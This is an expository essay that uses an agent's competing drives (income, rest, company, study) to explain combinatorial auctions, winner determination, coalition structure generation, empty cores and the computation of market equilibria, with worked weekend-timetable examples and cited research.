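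Short descriptions help less when only some of the drives have them. If every drive can describe its valuation briefly, they can all do so. But Qiu and colleagues found that adding many simple parties to a group of complex ones can make the problem harder. The share that polynomial communication can guarantee falls from 63% to 50% with XOS valuations, and from a half to a third with subadditive valuations.

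The construction for XOS valuations resembles a timetable. Each simple drive wants every block on one particular day. Each complex drive needs blocks at its own time of day, and any one of a huge number of small sets of days would satisfy it. If one of these sets suits all the complex drives, they can share those days and leave the rest to the simple drives. Finding that common set takes exponential communication, even though the simple drives' preferences are fully known. This difficulty arises only when there are many simple drives, because with a few, the agent can try every way of satisfying them and divide what is left among the complex drives.

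Even when drives know everything about one another, finding a good division can be computationally hard. *On the Hardness of Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* shows that the 82% barrier also applies to submodular valuations with short descriptions, so no polynomial method can guarantee a larger share unless P equals NP. *On the Complexity of Computing an Equilibrium in Combinatorial Auctions* (2014) considers two parties with identical submodular valuations, who have nothing to tell each other. Finding a division that no single transfer improves is still as hard as any problem in PLS, the class of searches for an option that no small change improves. No polynomial method is known for the hardest problems in PLS.

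Choosing which drives to satisfy is NP-hard even if each drive wants only one bundle and reports it. Nisan and Segal still thought communication was the worse bottleneck in practice, because by 2006 computers could find the best allocation for hundreds of items once the bids were in. For drives that can read one another's short descriptions, computation becomes the main bottleneck instead.

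## Choosing the best combination of trades

Suppose the drives have finished communicating and each has stated its offers. An offer consists of a bundle of items and what the bundle is worth to the drive, in a currency that all the drives accept. A central process must now decide which offers to accept, aiming for the highest total value without accepting two offers that include the same item. Auction theorists call this the winner determination problem.

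Take four free blocks of time and six offers:

| Offer | Drive | Blocks | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double shift | Income | Friday evening, Saturday morning | 6 |
| Day trip | Company | Saturday morning, Saturday evening | 7 |
| Two nights in | Rest | Friday evening, Saturday evening | 6 |
| Late party | Company | Saturday evening, Sunday morning | 5 |
| Lie-in | Rest | Sunday morning | 2 |
| Single shift | Income | Friday evening | 1 |

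A greedy method accepts the most valuable offer, then the most valuable one still compatible with it, and so on. Here it picks the day trip, the lie-in and the single shift, for a total of 10. But the double shift and the late party fill the same four blocks and are worth 11. The greedy method misses this better combination because the day trip clashes with both.

Sandholm, in *Optimal Winner Determination Algorithms*, writes the problem as an integer program. Let pⱼ be the value of offer j and Sⱼ its bundle, and let xⱼ be 1 if the process accepts the offer and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to

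maximise Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ

subject to Σ xⱼ ≤ 1 for every item i, adding up over the offers whose bundle Sⱼ contains i, with every xⱼ equal to 0 or 1.

For Saturday evening, the constraint allows at most one of the day trip, the two nights in and the late party. If the xⱼ could be fractions, the problem would be a linear program and easy to solve. The best fractional solution consists of half of the double shift, half of the day trip, half of the two nights in and all of the lie-in, for a total of 11.5. No single timetable is worth more than 11, so no lottery over timetables can have an expected value of 11.5, but the figure is still useful as an upper limit.

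Mathematicians already knew this program as weighted set packing, the problem of choosing non-overlapping sets with the greatest total weight. Each offer is a set, and its value is that set's weight, so any result about one problem applies to the other.

### Simple offers, hard choices

Deciding whether some compatible set of offers reaches a given total value is NP-complete. In *The Winner Determination Problem*, Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm prove this from another hard problem, deciding whether a network contains a given number of points with no links between them. They turn each point into an offer worth 1, and each link into an item that the offers at both its ends include. Two offers are then compatible exactly when their points are not linked. The problem is therefore hard even if all offers have the same value and no item appears in more than two of them.

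Choosing the best combination of trades also stays hard if no offer includes more than three items. With at most two items per offer, it becomes a matching problem, which computers can solve quickly. But even with two items per offer, the problem is hard again if drives can make either-or offers, such as a run on Tuesday or Thursday but not both.

The problem can also be hard without complements. Suppose one drive values each block of time at its length, while a second values time at twice its length up to t hours and gets nothing from any beyond that. Their total value can't exceed the combined length of all the blocks plus t, and it reaches that limit only if the second drive's blocks add up to exactly t. Finding such a set of blocks is much the same as the equal-split problem and, as before, is hard only when the numbers have very many digits.

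Fast methods can guarantee part of the best total, but often only a small part:

| Offers | Share that a fast method guarantees | Share that no fast method can guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bundles of m items | 1/√m | Anything that shrinks significantly more slowly than 1/√m | NP ≠ ZPP |
| Up to three items, all offers worth the same | About 75% | More than about 99% | P ≠ NP |
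| Up to k items, for large k | About 2/k | Slightly more than 12/k | NP is not contained in BPP |

ZPP and BPP contain the problems that randomised methods can solve in polynomial time, without error for ZPP and with rare errors for BPP. Most theorists expect all three assumptions to hold.

For sixty items, the 1/√m guarantee is about 13% of the best total. A greedy method achieves this guarantee by ranking offers by value divided by the square root of the number of items in the offer. On the weekend example, this method also gets 10 out of 11, far better than its guarantee. Lehmann and colleagues think even a guarantee of half the best total is of limited use in real auctions.

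The methods for small bundles usually start with a greedy selection and improve it by swapping in a few offers for the ones they clash with. Like the small trades between drives, these swaps can get stuck. In 2000 Piotr Berman found that they get stuck at better selections if each swap must raise the sum of the squared values rather than the sum of the values. This guarantees a share of about 2/(k + 1), and researchers took more than two decades to do slightly better for large k. *Improved Approximation for Weighted k-Set Packing via a Simple Two-Phase Approach* (2026) raised the guarantee again. Progress has been slow because no fast method can beat the limit of 12/k, which Lee, Svensson and Thiery proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Hardness for k-Set Packing and k-Matroid Intersection* (2024). As bundles grow, the guaranteed share must therefore shrink at least in proportion to 1/k.

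### When the drives already hold the items

So far nobody has owned the blocks. Drives with a status quo already hold them, so an offer may include items to give up as well as items to receive. A market for such offers is a combinatorial exchange. Write qᵢⱼ for the number of units of item i that offer j takes, with a negative number if it supplies them. The value pⱼ is also negative if the drive wants compensation. The constraint for each item becomes

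Σⱼ qᵢⱼxⱼ ≤ 0,

so the accepted offers can't take more of anything than they supply. Rejecting every offer keeps the status quo and gives a total of 0. A positive total is a surplus, which side payments can divide so that every drive involved gains.

Approximation helps much less here. Suppose a fourth drive, for study, holds all four blocks in the example and will give them up only together, for at least 10.5. The double shift and the late party are worth 11 in total, which leaves a surplus of 0.5. The greedy selection is worth only 10, so it leads to no trade and none of that surplus is gained, even though it reaches 91% of the best total value.

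The same construction works with any list of offers. If the study drive asks for slightly less than some target total, a worthwhile trade exists exactly when the other drives' offers can reach the target. Deciding whether any worthwhile trade exists is therefore NP-hard. A fast method that guaranteed even a millionth of the best surplus could be used to decide this, so no such method exists unless P equals NP.

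These constraints assume free disposal, meaning that an item can go unused at no cost. That is reasonable for a spare evening but not for a dog that needs walking. Without free disposal, the "at most" in each constraint becomes "exactly". Sandholm, Suri, Gilpin and Levine showed in 2002 that even finding a set of offers that uses every item, whatever the set's value, is then NP-complete. For example, if the only offers were the double shift, the day trip, the two nights in and the lie-in, no compatible set would fill all four blocks. Drives can always keep the status quo, but finding any other exact fit can be just as hard.

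In their experiments, problems without free disposal tended to take longer to solve. Exchanges with a single unit of each item were easy, while exchanges with many units of each were extremely hard.

### Patterns that make the choice easy

Some kinds of offer allow a quick exact answer:

- **Nested bundles.** Any two bundles either have nothing in common or one contains the other, as with a morning, the day it belongs to and the week that includes the day. Working from the smallest bundles upwards, the process compares each offer with the best total from the offers inside it.
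- **Intervals.** The items have a natural order and every offer is for an unbroken run of them.
- **Identical items with diminishing value.** The process lists what each extra hour is worth to each drive and accepts the highest figures until the hours run out.
- **One item per drive.** This is a matching problem.
- **Few items.** A table of the best total for every possible set of m items takes about 3ᵐ steps to fill in. That is a few seconds for twenty items at a billion steps a second, but around a trillion years for sixty.

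Intervals suit a timetable because blocks of time come in order. In the example, the offer of two nights in is the only one with a gap. Without it, the process can go through the weekend once and record the best total so far after each block. That total is either the previous block's total or, if higher, the value of an offer that ends with the current block plus the best total before that offer starts. The totals are 1 after Friday evening, then 6, 8 and finally 11.

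Either-or offers also make this method impractical when many drives make them. If each of many drives wants one of three possible intervals, deciding whether all of them can have one is NP-complete. The process would have to record the best total for every combination of drives already satisfied, so each drive with an either-or offer doubles the size of the table. That is manageable for three such drives, but twenty make the table about a million times larger.

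### How search skips most combinations

When offers fit none of these patterns, solvers use branch-and-bound search. They split the problem into cases, calculate an upper limit on each case's value, and drop any case that can't beat the best answer so far.

In the weekend example, the greedy selection has a total of 10. The linear program gives an upper limit of 11.5, so a better combination might exist. The solver then tries both accepting and rejecting the day trip. If it accepts the trip, only the lie-in and the single shift remain compatible, and the total is 10. If it rejects the trip, the linear program gives a limit of 11, reached by accepting the double shift and the late party in full. This is a workable timetable, so 11 is the best possible total. The solver has checked three cases instead of all 64 combinations of offers.

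Even without upper limits, a search that considers only compatible offers can be much smaller than one that tries every way to accept or reject them. For 100 offers, sixty items and at least three items per offer, Sandholm's bound on the number of branches is 6²⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, compared with about 10³⁰ ways to accept or reject the offers. The bound grows only polynomially with the number of offers when the set of items is fixed, but it grows exponentially with the number of items.

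Upper limits usually cut the search time by further orders of magnitude. They also help when an agent runs out of time and has to take the best selection the solver has found so far. In Sandholm's experiments, the solver found most of the value early, and the upper limit shows how much the agent could still be missing. If the selection's total is 10 and the limit is 11.5, the agent has at least about 87% of the best possible total, although it doesn't know whether a better selection exists.

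CABOB, a solver that Sandholm designed with Suri, Gilpin and Levine, adds several shortcuts. It keeps a diagram of which remaining offers clash. If the diagram splits into unconnected parts, CABOB solves each part separately, and it looks for offers whose removal would cause such a split. If no offers clash, it accepts them all, and if every offer clashes with every other, it accepts only the most valuable. In its designers' tests, CABOB was often faster than CPLEX, a leading commercial solver, and seldom drastically slower. Its running time hardly depended on the number of items. It also easily handled offers for small bundles, which had been hard for earlier programs.

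General-purpose solvers have also improved. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) used the solver Gurobi on 400 artificial auctions modelled on real ones, with 64 or 128 items and 250 or 500 offers. Calculating a standard set of payments, which requires solving winner determination repeatedly, took a geometric mean of 2.7 seconds. The slowest auction took ten minutes, over 200 times as long. An agent facing only cases like these could usually find the best combination quickly, but not always.

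It is also hard to predict which cases will be slow. *BundleFlow* (2025) cites an analysis in which test auctions based on scheduling were much easier than those based on neighbouring regions, whereas CABOB had found scheduling the hardest. But a computer can often predict when a greedy method will come close to the best total. *Learning Structural Hardness for Combinatorial Auctions* (2026) trained a model on twenty features of the offers to predict how far the greedy total would fall short, and its predictions were off by about three percentage points on average. A combined method that used these predictions to choose how to handle each auction came within 0.51% of the best total on a mixed set. Neural networks did not beat conventional solvers at finding the best combination.

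### Repacking television stations

One of the largest practical tests was an auction that the US Federal Communications Commission ran in 2016 and 2017. The Commission bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the freed spectrum to wireless companies for $19.8 billion. Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown (2017) describe the software behind the auction in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*.

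Direct trades between stations and wireless companies would have been difficult. A wireless company needs a large continuous block of spectrum, so it would have had to buy out every station in that block, and any one of them could have held out for an exorbitant price. Congress removed this obstacle by guaranteeing each station a channel free of interference, though not necessarily its current one. A similar change could help drives. For example, if the rest drive has a right to one free evening a week rather than to Tuesday evening, it can no longer veto every plan that uses Tuesday.

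The auction lowered the price offered to each station in steps. Before each reduction, the software checked whether the station could stay on air alongside every station that had already declined to sell. If it couldn't, its price stopped falling. Each check is an NP-complete problem. The full dataset covered 2,990 stations and nearly 2.6 million pairs of channel assignments that would interfere. A single auction could require tens of thousands of checks.

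In simulated auctions, looking for a free channel settled more than 97% of the checks on the main band. Newman and colleagues tested their program, SATFC, on 10,000 of the remaining checks. It solved 88% within a second and 96% within a minute. The best off-the-shelf program solved 80% within a minute, and two leading integer-programming solvers each solved fewer than half.

SATFC did well partly because each problem differed only slightly from one it had already solved. It first tried moving only the new station's neighbours. It also stored earlier answers, since a group of stations that fits still fits if some of them leave. A person could similarly fit a new commitment into a working timetable by moving only what it clashes with.

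In national simulations, SATFC settled 99.9% of all checks and the simple search for a free channel settled 98%. The simple search still lost almost three times as much of the stations' value as SATFC did, because the auction treated each unsettled check as proof that a station couldn't stay on air.

The auction also never tried to find the best combination of stations to buy out. Newman and colleagues could not compute that combination for the whole country, even with several days of computing time, so it is unknown how close the national result came to it. They could compute it for 218 stations around New York, where the auction with SATFC lost only 4.8% more value than the best possible result. Quick checks of one change at a time therefore led to a nearly optimal outcome in that region.

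### Matching kidneys

Kidney exchange is closer to barter among drives. Many patients have a willing donor whose kidney isn't compatible with them. Exchange programmes arrange rings in which each donor gives to the next patient, as in the weekend example where each drive takes another's block. A donor with no patient of their own can start a chain instead.

In kidney exchange, the difficulty of finding the largest number of transplants depends on how long the rings can be, according to *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025). The problem is tractable if every ring has two pairs, or if rings and chains can be any length. It is NP-hard if the maximum ring length is three or more.

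Programmes set a maximum ring length partly because a donor might back out once their own patient has a kidney. To prevent this, hospitals often carry out all the operations in a ring at the same time, which is difficult for long rings. Illness or a failed compatibility test can also ruin a whole ring. Drives that keep their agreements won't back out, so they have less need for a maximum. Removing it could make the search easy again, at least when each drive gives and receives a single item.

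Barkel and colleagues tested 49 methods on 4,320 artificial cases that resemble British data. The cases had between 50 and 1,000 pairs of patients and donors, and maximum ring lengths of three to six. The best results, with a limit of one hour per case, were:

| Aim | Cases solved | Average time, counting unsolved cases as an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Most transplants | 2,152 of 2,160 | 24 seconds |
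| Highest total value | 1,772 of 2,160 | 13 minutes |

Tight upper limits help explain this success. When the aim was to maximise the number of transplants, the best formulations had a linear-programming limit that averaged only 0.09 of a transplant above the true maximum, so the solver could discard most alternatives at once. With some other formulations, the gap was more than three transplants. The limits were less tight when transplants had different values, as trades among drives probably would. Most of the unsolved cases had many pairs, few unpaired donors, or long rings and chains.

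Barkel and colleagues expect existing methods to be sufficient for current real programmes. They also point out that the best set of transplants today may not be best in the long run, because it can leave hard-to-match patients with fewer options later. Drives that use up their easiest trades could have the same problem.

### What drives may lack

All these markets begin with a list of items. The Federal Communications Commission knew every station and channel, and had worked out in advance which assignments would interfere. But nobody has a complete list of the ways they could spend a year. A solver can only select from the offers it is given, so a person may miss a better arrangement because one of its parts, such as a job in another town, never occurred to them.

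Their offers are also short. A patient needs one kidney, and a standard generator of test auctions gives each bidder at most five alternatives by default. A drive whose preferences depend on how a whole week fits together may need a huge number of offers just to express them. If the drives do list nearly every bundle, the length of the list becomes the bottleneck, and filling in the table for a small number of items takes time only polynomial in that length.

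Finally, these markets have a trusted clearing house that collects the offers and has a powerful computer. Honest drives could trust one, but it would have to be part of the same agent. A person planning the week uses time and attention that the drives could have used for something else. The developers of SATFC could also use years of computing time on simulated auctions, because they knew which stations and constraints would appear in the real one. People can prepare similarly for a routine that changes little from week to week, but much less well for a new job or a first child.

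## Deciding which drives should act together

Planning for all the drives at once takes time and attention, so an agent might divide them into groups and plan for each group separately. Each planning problem would be smaller, but the agent would miss any trade between drives in different groups. It then has to decide which drives to group together.

Game theorists call such a group a coalition, and they call a division of all the drives into separate coalitions a coalition structure. A characteristic function v gives the value v(S) that each coalition S can achieve by planning together, measured in a currency that its members can share. The value of a coalition structure is the sum of its coalitions' values, and the agent wants the structure with the highest total.

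### When all the drives should plan together

The agent doesn't need to search if merging two coalitions never lowers their total value, so that

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T)

for any coalitions S and T with no members in common. Values with this property are superadditive. The grand coalition, which contains every drive, is then at least as good as any other structure. The usual argument that nearly all cases are like this is that a merged coalition could, at worst, carry out the plans its parts would have made separately.

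In *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999) give several reasons why merging can still lower the total. The members of a larger coalition have to communicate more, their planning problem may be much harder, and they may run out of time before they solve it. Companies that merge may also face antitrust penalties, but for honest drives the only drawback is the time and computation that search takes. If search took neither, the grand coalition of all the drives would always be best. The agent therefore has to choose how to group its drives only because planning takes time and computation, and choosing the groups takes more computation.

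### How much of the search an agent can skip

When a new drive appears, it can enter any existing coalition or form one of its own, so each structure with three coalitions leads to four new structures. The number of structures, called the Bell number, therefore grows faster than exponentially:

| Drives | Possible coalitions | Coalition structures | Structures to examine before any guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
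| 5 | 31 | 52 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 | 512 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 51,724,158,235,372 | 524,288 |

The last column follows from a theorem by Sandholm and colleagues. If no coalition has a negative value, an agent with n drives must examine 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures to be sure that the best one so far reaches some fixed share of the highest possible total. The guaranteed share is then 1/n.

Four drives, for example, have fifteen possible structures. The agent first examines the grand coalition and the seven ways to divide the drives into two coalitions. Every possible coalition appears in at least one of these eight structures. The best of the fifteen structures contains at most four coalitions, each worth no more than the best of the eight, so the best of the eight is worth at least a quarter as much as the best of the fifteen. If the agent had skipped even one coalition, that coalition might have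 been worth more than all the others combined.

The agent can't count on more than a quarter at this stage. If each drive achieves 1 alone and every larger coalition achieves nothing, the highest total is 4, but none of the eight structures is worth more than 1. Examining just one more structure, in which every drive is alone, raises the guarantee to a half. The agent can then continue with the structures that have the most coalitions. For ten drives, the guarantees are:

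| Structures examined | Guaranteed share of the highest total |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 512 | None |
| 512 | 1/10 |
| 513 | 1/5 |
| 1,308 | 1/3 |
| 30,015 | 1/2 |
| 115,975 | All of it |

Searching the structures in a different order can be quicker. *Coalition Structure Generation*, by Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues, describes an order that guarantees at least half the highest total for nine agents after searching about 2,000 structures, compared with about 10,000 for the original order.

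### Finding the best structure

Choosing coalitions is the winner determination problem with drives as the items and each coalition as an offer for the drives it contains. Finding the best structure is therefore NP-hard if the agent has a list of valuable coalitions and all others are worth nothing. If it has a value for every coalition, it can use dynamic programming, filling in the same kind of table as for a small number of items.

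Let f(C) be the most that the members of coalition C can achieve if they are free to split up. For a single drive, this is v(C). For a larger coalition,

f(C) = max{v(C), f(C′) + f(C″)},

where the maximum covers every way to split C into two parts, C′ and C″. Rahwan and colleagues work through a case with four agents, which could be drives for income, rest, company and study. Alone, they achieve 30, 40, 25 and 45. The larger coalitions have these values:

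| Coalition | Planning together | Best total after a split |
|---|---|---|
| Income, rest | 50 | 70 |
| Income, company | 60 | 55 |
| Income, study | 80 | 75 |
| Rest, company | 55 | 65 |
| Rest, study | 70 | 85 |
| Company, study | 80 | 70 |
| Income, rest, company | 90 | 100 |
| Income, rest, study | 120 | 120 |
| Income, company, study | 100 | 110 |
| Rest, company, study | 115 | 120 |
| All four | 140 | 150 |

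The drives for company and study do better when they plan together, as when someone joins a study group. Income, company and study do best if income plans alone, for a total of 30 + 80 = 110. Adding rest, which also plans alone, brings the total to 150, more than the 140 from the grand coalition of all four drives.

For n drives, this method takes (3ⁿ − 1)/2 steps. With four drives that is 40 steps, so checking all fifteen structures would be quicker. At a billion steps a second, the method takes seconds for twenty drives, while checking all the structures would take over fourteen hours. The method would take 29 hours for thirty drives and about 190 years for forty.

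Dynamic programming also gives no answer until it finishes. Anytime methods produce a usable structure early and keep improving it. One of them sorts structures into classes by the sizes of their coalitions. With eight drives, one class contains every structure with coalitions of one, three and four drives. Adding the highest coalition value for each of these sizes gives an upper limit for the class, which lets the method skip classes as branch-and-bound search does. A combination of this method with dynamic programming solved random cases with thirty agents in seconds, but Rahwan and colleagues thought it unlikely to handle forty agents.

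*A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) reports that exact methods can still handle only around thirty agents. It presents SALDAE, a program that handles thousands by repeatedly splitting and merging coalitions. Whenever SALDAE finds a better structure, it examines the structures on a path between that one and the previous best. It compared well with earlier methods on nine standard types of problem. But for a hundred drives with arbitrary values, any guarantee of how close an answer is to the best would require examining 2⁹⁹ structures, so SALDAE's answers could be far from the best.

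An agent with ten or twenty drives doesn't need such methods if it knows what each coalition of drives can achieve, but learning this may be the harder part. The value v(S) of a coalition S is the value of its best joint plan, and finding that plan can itself be NP-hard. Twenty drives have more than a million possible coalitions, each with its own planning problem.

A characteristic function also gives each coalition a single value, regardless of how the other drives are grouped. This is often wrong for drives that share one week, because an evening that one coalition uses is unavailable to the rest. If values can depend on the whole structure in any way, the agent can't infer the value of one structure from the values of others. It then has to examine every structure to be sure of finding the best, which is easy for five drives but not for twenty.

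### When most drives don't affect one another

The search is much shorter if each drive interacts with only a few others. These interactions form a network in which two drives are linked if the presence of one can change how much the other adds to some coalition. Rahwan and colleagues prove that at least one of the best structures contains only coalitions whose members are connected through links within the coalition. If twenty drives form a chain, with each linked only to its neighbours, the agent needs to consider only the 210 coalitions without gaps. It can then find the best structure in one pass along the chain, as it could with offers for unbroken runs of time.

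This also works for many other networks, as long as they are close to a tree in shape. The number of steps then grows only in proportion to the number of drives. But having few links doesn't always make the problem easy. Finding the best structure is NP-hard even for some networks that can be drawn on a page without links crossing, and where a coalition's value is just the sum of the good and bad effects along its links.

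Interchangeable drives also shorten the search, because the agent only has to consider how many drives of each type are in a coalition. With n drives of t types, the search takes on the order of n²ᵗ steps, or about 160,000 for twenty drives of two types.

### Agreements that keep coming undone

Some drives may leave the best structure if they can get more by forming a different coalition, which depends on how each existing coalition divides its value. A division is in the core if the members of every possible coalition together receive at least as much as that coalition could achieve by itself. Only a structure with the highest total value can have such a division, because in any other structure the members of at least one coalition from the best structure receive less than they could achieve together.

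Even the best structure may have no stable division. In 1981 the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen used this possibility to argue that the Coase theorem can fail when there are more than two parties. Their example concerned a laundry and two polluting factories, but the parties could equally be three drives, A, B and C:

| Coalition | Value |
|---|---|
| A alone | 3 |
| B alone | 8 |
| C alone | 24 |
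| A and B | 15 |
| A and C | 31 |
| B and C | 36 |
| All three | 40 |

The grand coalition is best because it achieves 40, while any pair and the remaining drive achieve only 39 between them. For it to be stable, A and B must together receive at least 15, A and C at least 31, and B and C at least 36. These minimums add up to 82. Each drive belongs to two of the pairs, so the three pairs' shares add up to twice the total, or 80. No division can meet all three minimums, so the core is empty.

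Suppose the three begin by agreeing to take 4.75, 9.75 and 25.5. B and C receive 35.25 between them, but could have 36 without A. Coase, in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, traced what happens if one pair after another makes a new agreement and shares the gain equally:

| Current agreement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4.75 | 9.75 | 25.5 |
| B and C | 3 | 10.125 | 25.875 |
| A and C | 4.06 | 8 | 26.94 |
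| A and B | 5.53 | 9.47 | 24 |

B and C can now gain from another agreement, and the cycle continues. Aivazian and Callen concluded that without transaction costs there would be "endless recontracting".

Coase accepted the arithmetic but disputed the conclusion. Over many rounds, the three parties average about 4.33, 9.33 and 25.33, so each would have done better by keeping the original agreement. They could protect that agreement with penalties. For example, C could promise to pay 20 to any party it leaves out of a later deal.

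Honest drives would keep their agreements without penalties. A committee whose members can veto any loss would also be safe, since every breakaway from the three-way agreement harms the drive left behind. Even if B and C make a deal first, all three can later replace it with one that shares out the extra unit, and they would do so if they accept any improvement without holding out for more. The instability in this example therefore comes from haggling and enforcement, and drives without those problems can still reach the best structure.

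Empty cores may also be fairly unusual with three parties. If A and B could achieve only 12 together, a division of 4, 8 and 28 would be stable. Robson (2012), in *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining*, calculated that a stable division exists in five cases out of six if the grand coalition is best and all possible gains to the pairs are equally likely. But we have no particular reason to expect the gains from real trades to be spread so evenly.

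### Breakaways that are hard to find

An agent can check whether a division among three drives is stable by comparing a few numbers, but with twenty drives, over a million coalitions might leave. *Computing Shapley Values, Manipulating Value Division Schemes, and Checking Core Membership*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, proves that testing whether a division is in the core is coNP-complete, even if values are superadditive and come from separate tasks that each involve only three drives. Even when the grand coalition is known to be best, checking whether a given division will hold it together can therefore be hard.

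In this construction, each task is worth one unit and needs a central drive and at least one of two particular helpers. The central drive receives half a unit less than the total value of the tasks, and each helper receives a small fraction of a unit. Drives can gain by breaking away only if the central drive can complete every task with a small enough group of helpers. Finding such a group is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

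Finding a stable division is easy if each drive adds at least as much to a large coalition as to any smaller one within it. Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings show in *Computational Coalition Formation* that, in this case, the drives can join the grand coalition one at a time, in any order, and each take the value it adds. The resulting division is always in the core, and with twenty drives the agent can calculate it from the values of only twenty coalitions.

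Drives may stay together because a better coalition is hard to find. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that a division is stable in practice if nobody can find the coalition that would gain by leaving. Robson shows that the cost of making agreements can also stabilize a division in Aivazian and Callen's example. If each two-way agreement cost 2⅔ and a three-way agreement cost 3, the three parties would have only 37 to share, but they could divide it in a way that no pair would want to undo. Hard search offers little protection in small groups, since three or four drives could check every possible coalition almost at once.

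## Prices and bargaining solutions as shortcuts

Drives might not need to search for individual trades. If an agent could put the right price on every block of time, each drive could sell what it holds and buy what it likes best with the proceeds, without looking for partners. Prices can convey much of the information drives need from one another, but the agent has to work out the prices first. Alternatively, the drives could agree on a formula that picks one of the available outcomes, and compute that outcome directly.

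### Prices for a twelve-week plan

Suppose a person has 24 weekend days and 24 free weekday evenings over the next twelve weeks, and the drives for rest and company each hold 12 days and 12 evenings. An evening is worth 1 to each drive, and a weekend day is worth 3 to rest and 2 to company. These utilities are linear, meaning that each extra day or evening is worth as much as the last, and the drives can divide days and evenings into any fraction.

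A market equilibrium consists of prices and an allocation that meet two conditions: each drive has the best bundle it can afford, and total demand for each good equals its supply. Here, a weekend day must cost twice as much as an evening. If it cost less, both drives would demand only days. If it cost more, the company drive would demand only evenings, and the rest drive couldn't afford all the days.

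At prices of 1 for an evening and 2 for a day, each drive's holdings are worth 36. Rest spends all of this on 18 days. Company gets equal value for money from either good, so it can do no better than to buy the other 6 days and all 24 evenings, which also cost 36. Rest's utility rises from 48 to 54, and company's stays at 36.

A price equilibrium leaves no drive worse off than before trading, because each drive can always afford to keep what it has. The allocation is also Pareto optimal if every drive always wants more of something.

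In 1959 Eisenberg and Gale published an indirect way to compute equilibrium prices. Give each drive i a fixed budget bᵢ, and write uᵢ for its utility. Their program finds the division that maximises

Σᵢ bᵢ log uᵢ

without using more of any good than there is. This is a convex program. Any mixture of two possible divisions is also possible, and the quantity to be maximised has diminishing returns, so a division that no small adjustment improves is the best of all. A computer that keeps making small improvements can't get stuck, as drives with indivisible items can, and standard methods get as close to the best division as required in polynomial time.

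The prices can also be calculated from the best division. Let vᵢⱼ be the value of a unit of good j to drive i. Giving the drive slightly more of the good raises the total at a rate of bᵢvᵢⱼ/uᵢ. This rate must be the same for every drive that receives some of the good, and no higher for any other drive, because otherwise moving a little of the good would raise the total. When the good's price is set to this rate, each drive receives only goods that give it the most utility for their price, and it spends exactly its budget. In the example, the price of a weekend day is 2, whether it is calculated for rest (36 × 3/54) or for company (36 × 2/36).

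Economists call a market with fixed budgets a Fisher market. In an exchange market, traders start with goods instead of money, so their budgets depend on the prices. The two drives have equal budgets at any prices because each holds half of everything, but most drives' holdings are less even. With linear utilities, computers can find an equilibrium in polynomial time in either kind of market.

### Equilibria that exist but are hard to find

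Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a wide range of exchange markets have an equilibrium. Their proof relies on a fixed-point theorem and gives no practical way to find one. NP-hardness is a poor measure of how hard it is to find an equilibrium, because one always exists in these markets. Theorists use a complexity class called PPAD instead.

PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to finding a dead end in a certain kind of building. Every room has at most one way in and one way out, and the doors open in only one direction. You start in a room that has a way out but no way in. You can never return to a room you have visited, because you would need another way into it, and the building has finitely many rooms, so you must eventually reach one with no way out. But a building with a short description can have exponentially many rooms, and no known method always finds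 a dead end in polynomial time. The PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class. They could be tractable even if P and NP differ, so PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness.

Even a slight departure from linear utilities makes equilibria hard to find. *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2009) shows that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in exchange markets where the value a trader places on each extra unit of a good can fall once, as when the first ten weekend days are worth 3 each and any more are worth 2. In these markets, the goods don't affect one another's value, and each trader holds and wants only a few of them. The proof turns two-player games into markets. One group of traders keeps every price between 1 and 2, so that the amount above 1 can represent how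 likely a player is to make a certain move. Other traders then force the prices to represent a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, which is also PPAD-complete to find.

Complements also cause difficulty. With Leontief utilities, goods are useful only in fixed proportions, such as one weekend day away for every evening spent preparing. *The Complexity of Non-Monotone Markets* (Chen, Paparas and Yannakakis, 2012) reports that Codenotti and co-authors showed that finding equilibria in exchange markets with these utilities is PPAD-hard. If an equilibrium isn't guaranteed to exist, deciding whether one does is NP-hard. But if budgets are fixed, the Eisenberg–Gale program still works, because doubling a bundle doubles its value. As with indivisible items, the problem becomes hard when the drives start with their own holdings.

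Holdings matter because a higher price makes a good's owner richer. Suppose a drive holds ten weekend days and wants equal numbers of days and evenings. If each costs 1, it can afford five of each. If the price of a day rises to 1.5 and evenings still cost 1, its holdings are worth 15 and it can afford six of each, so it wants more days at the higher price.

Chen, Paparas and Yannakakis call a market non-monotone if raising the price of some good that isn't in surplus increases demand for it. They proved that if a family of utilities can produce even one such market, approximate equilibria are PPAD-hard to find in markets that combine that family with linear utilities. They also settled the remaining cases for a standard family of utilities that ranges from perfect substitutes to perfect complements. Its elasticity of substitution measures how readily traders replace one good with another.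 The problem is tractable if the elasticity is at least a half, and PPAD-complete for any fixed value below that.

### Adjusting prices by trial and error

An agent could try to find the prices by raising those of goods in short supply and lowering those of goods in surplus. Léon Walras described this process, called tâtonnement, in 1874. It works well if the goods are gross substitutes.

The weekend days and evenings meet this condition, but the size of each price change still matters. If an evening costs 1, the drives together want about 18 of the 24 weekend days when a day costs 2.1, and about 37 when it costs 1.9. An agent that changes the price by 0.2 at a time could jump back and forth over the equilibrium forever. *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets* (2024) proves that prices in such markets quickly get close to equilibrium, and that smaller steps bring them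 closer. In its example of a market that cycles, prices reach the exact equilibrium if the step size adapts along the way.

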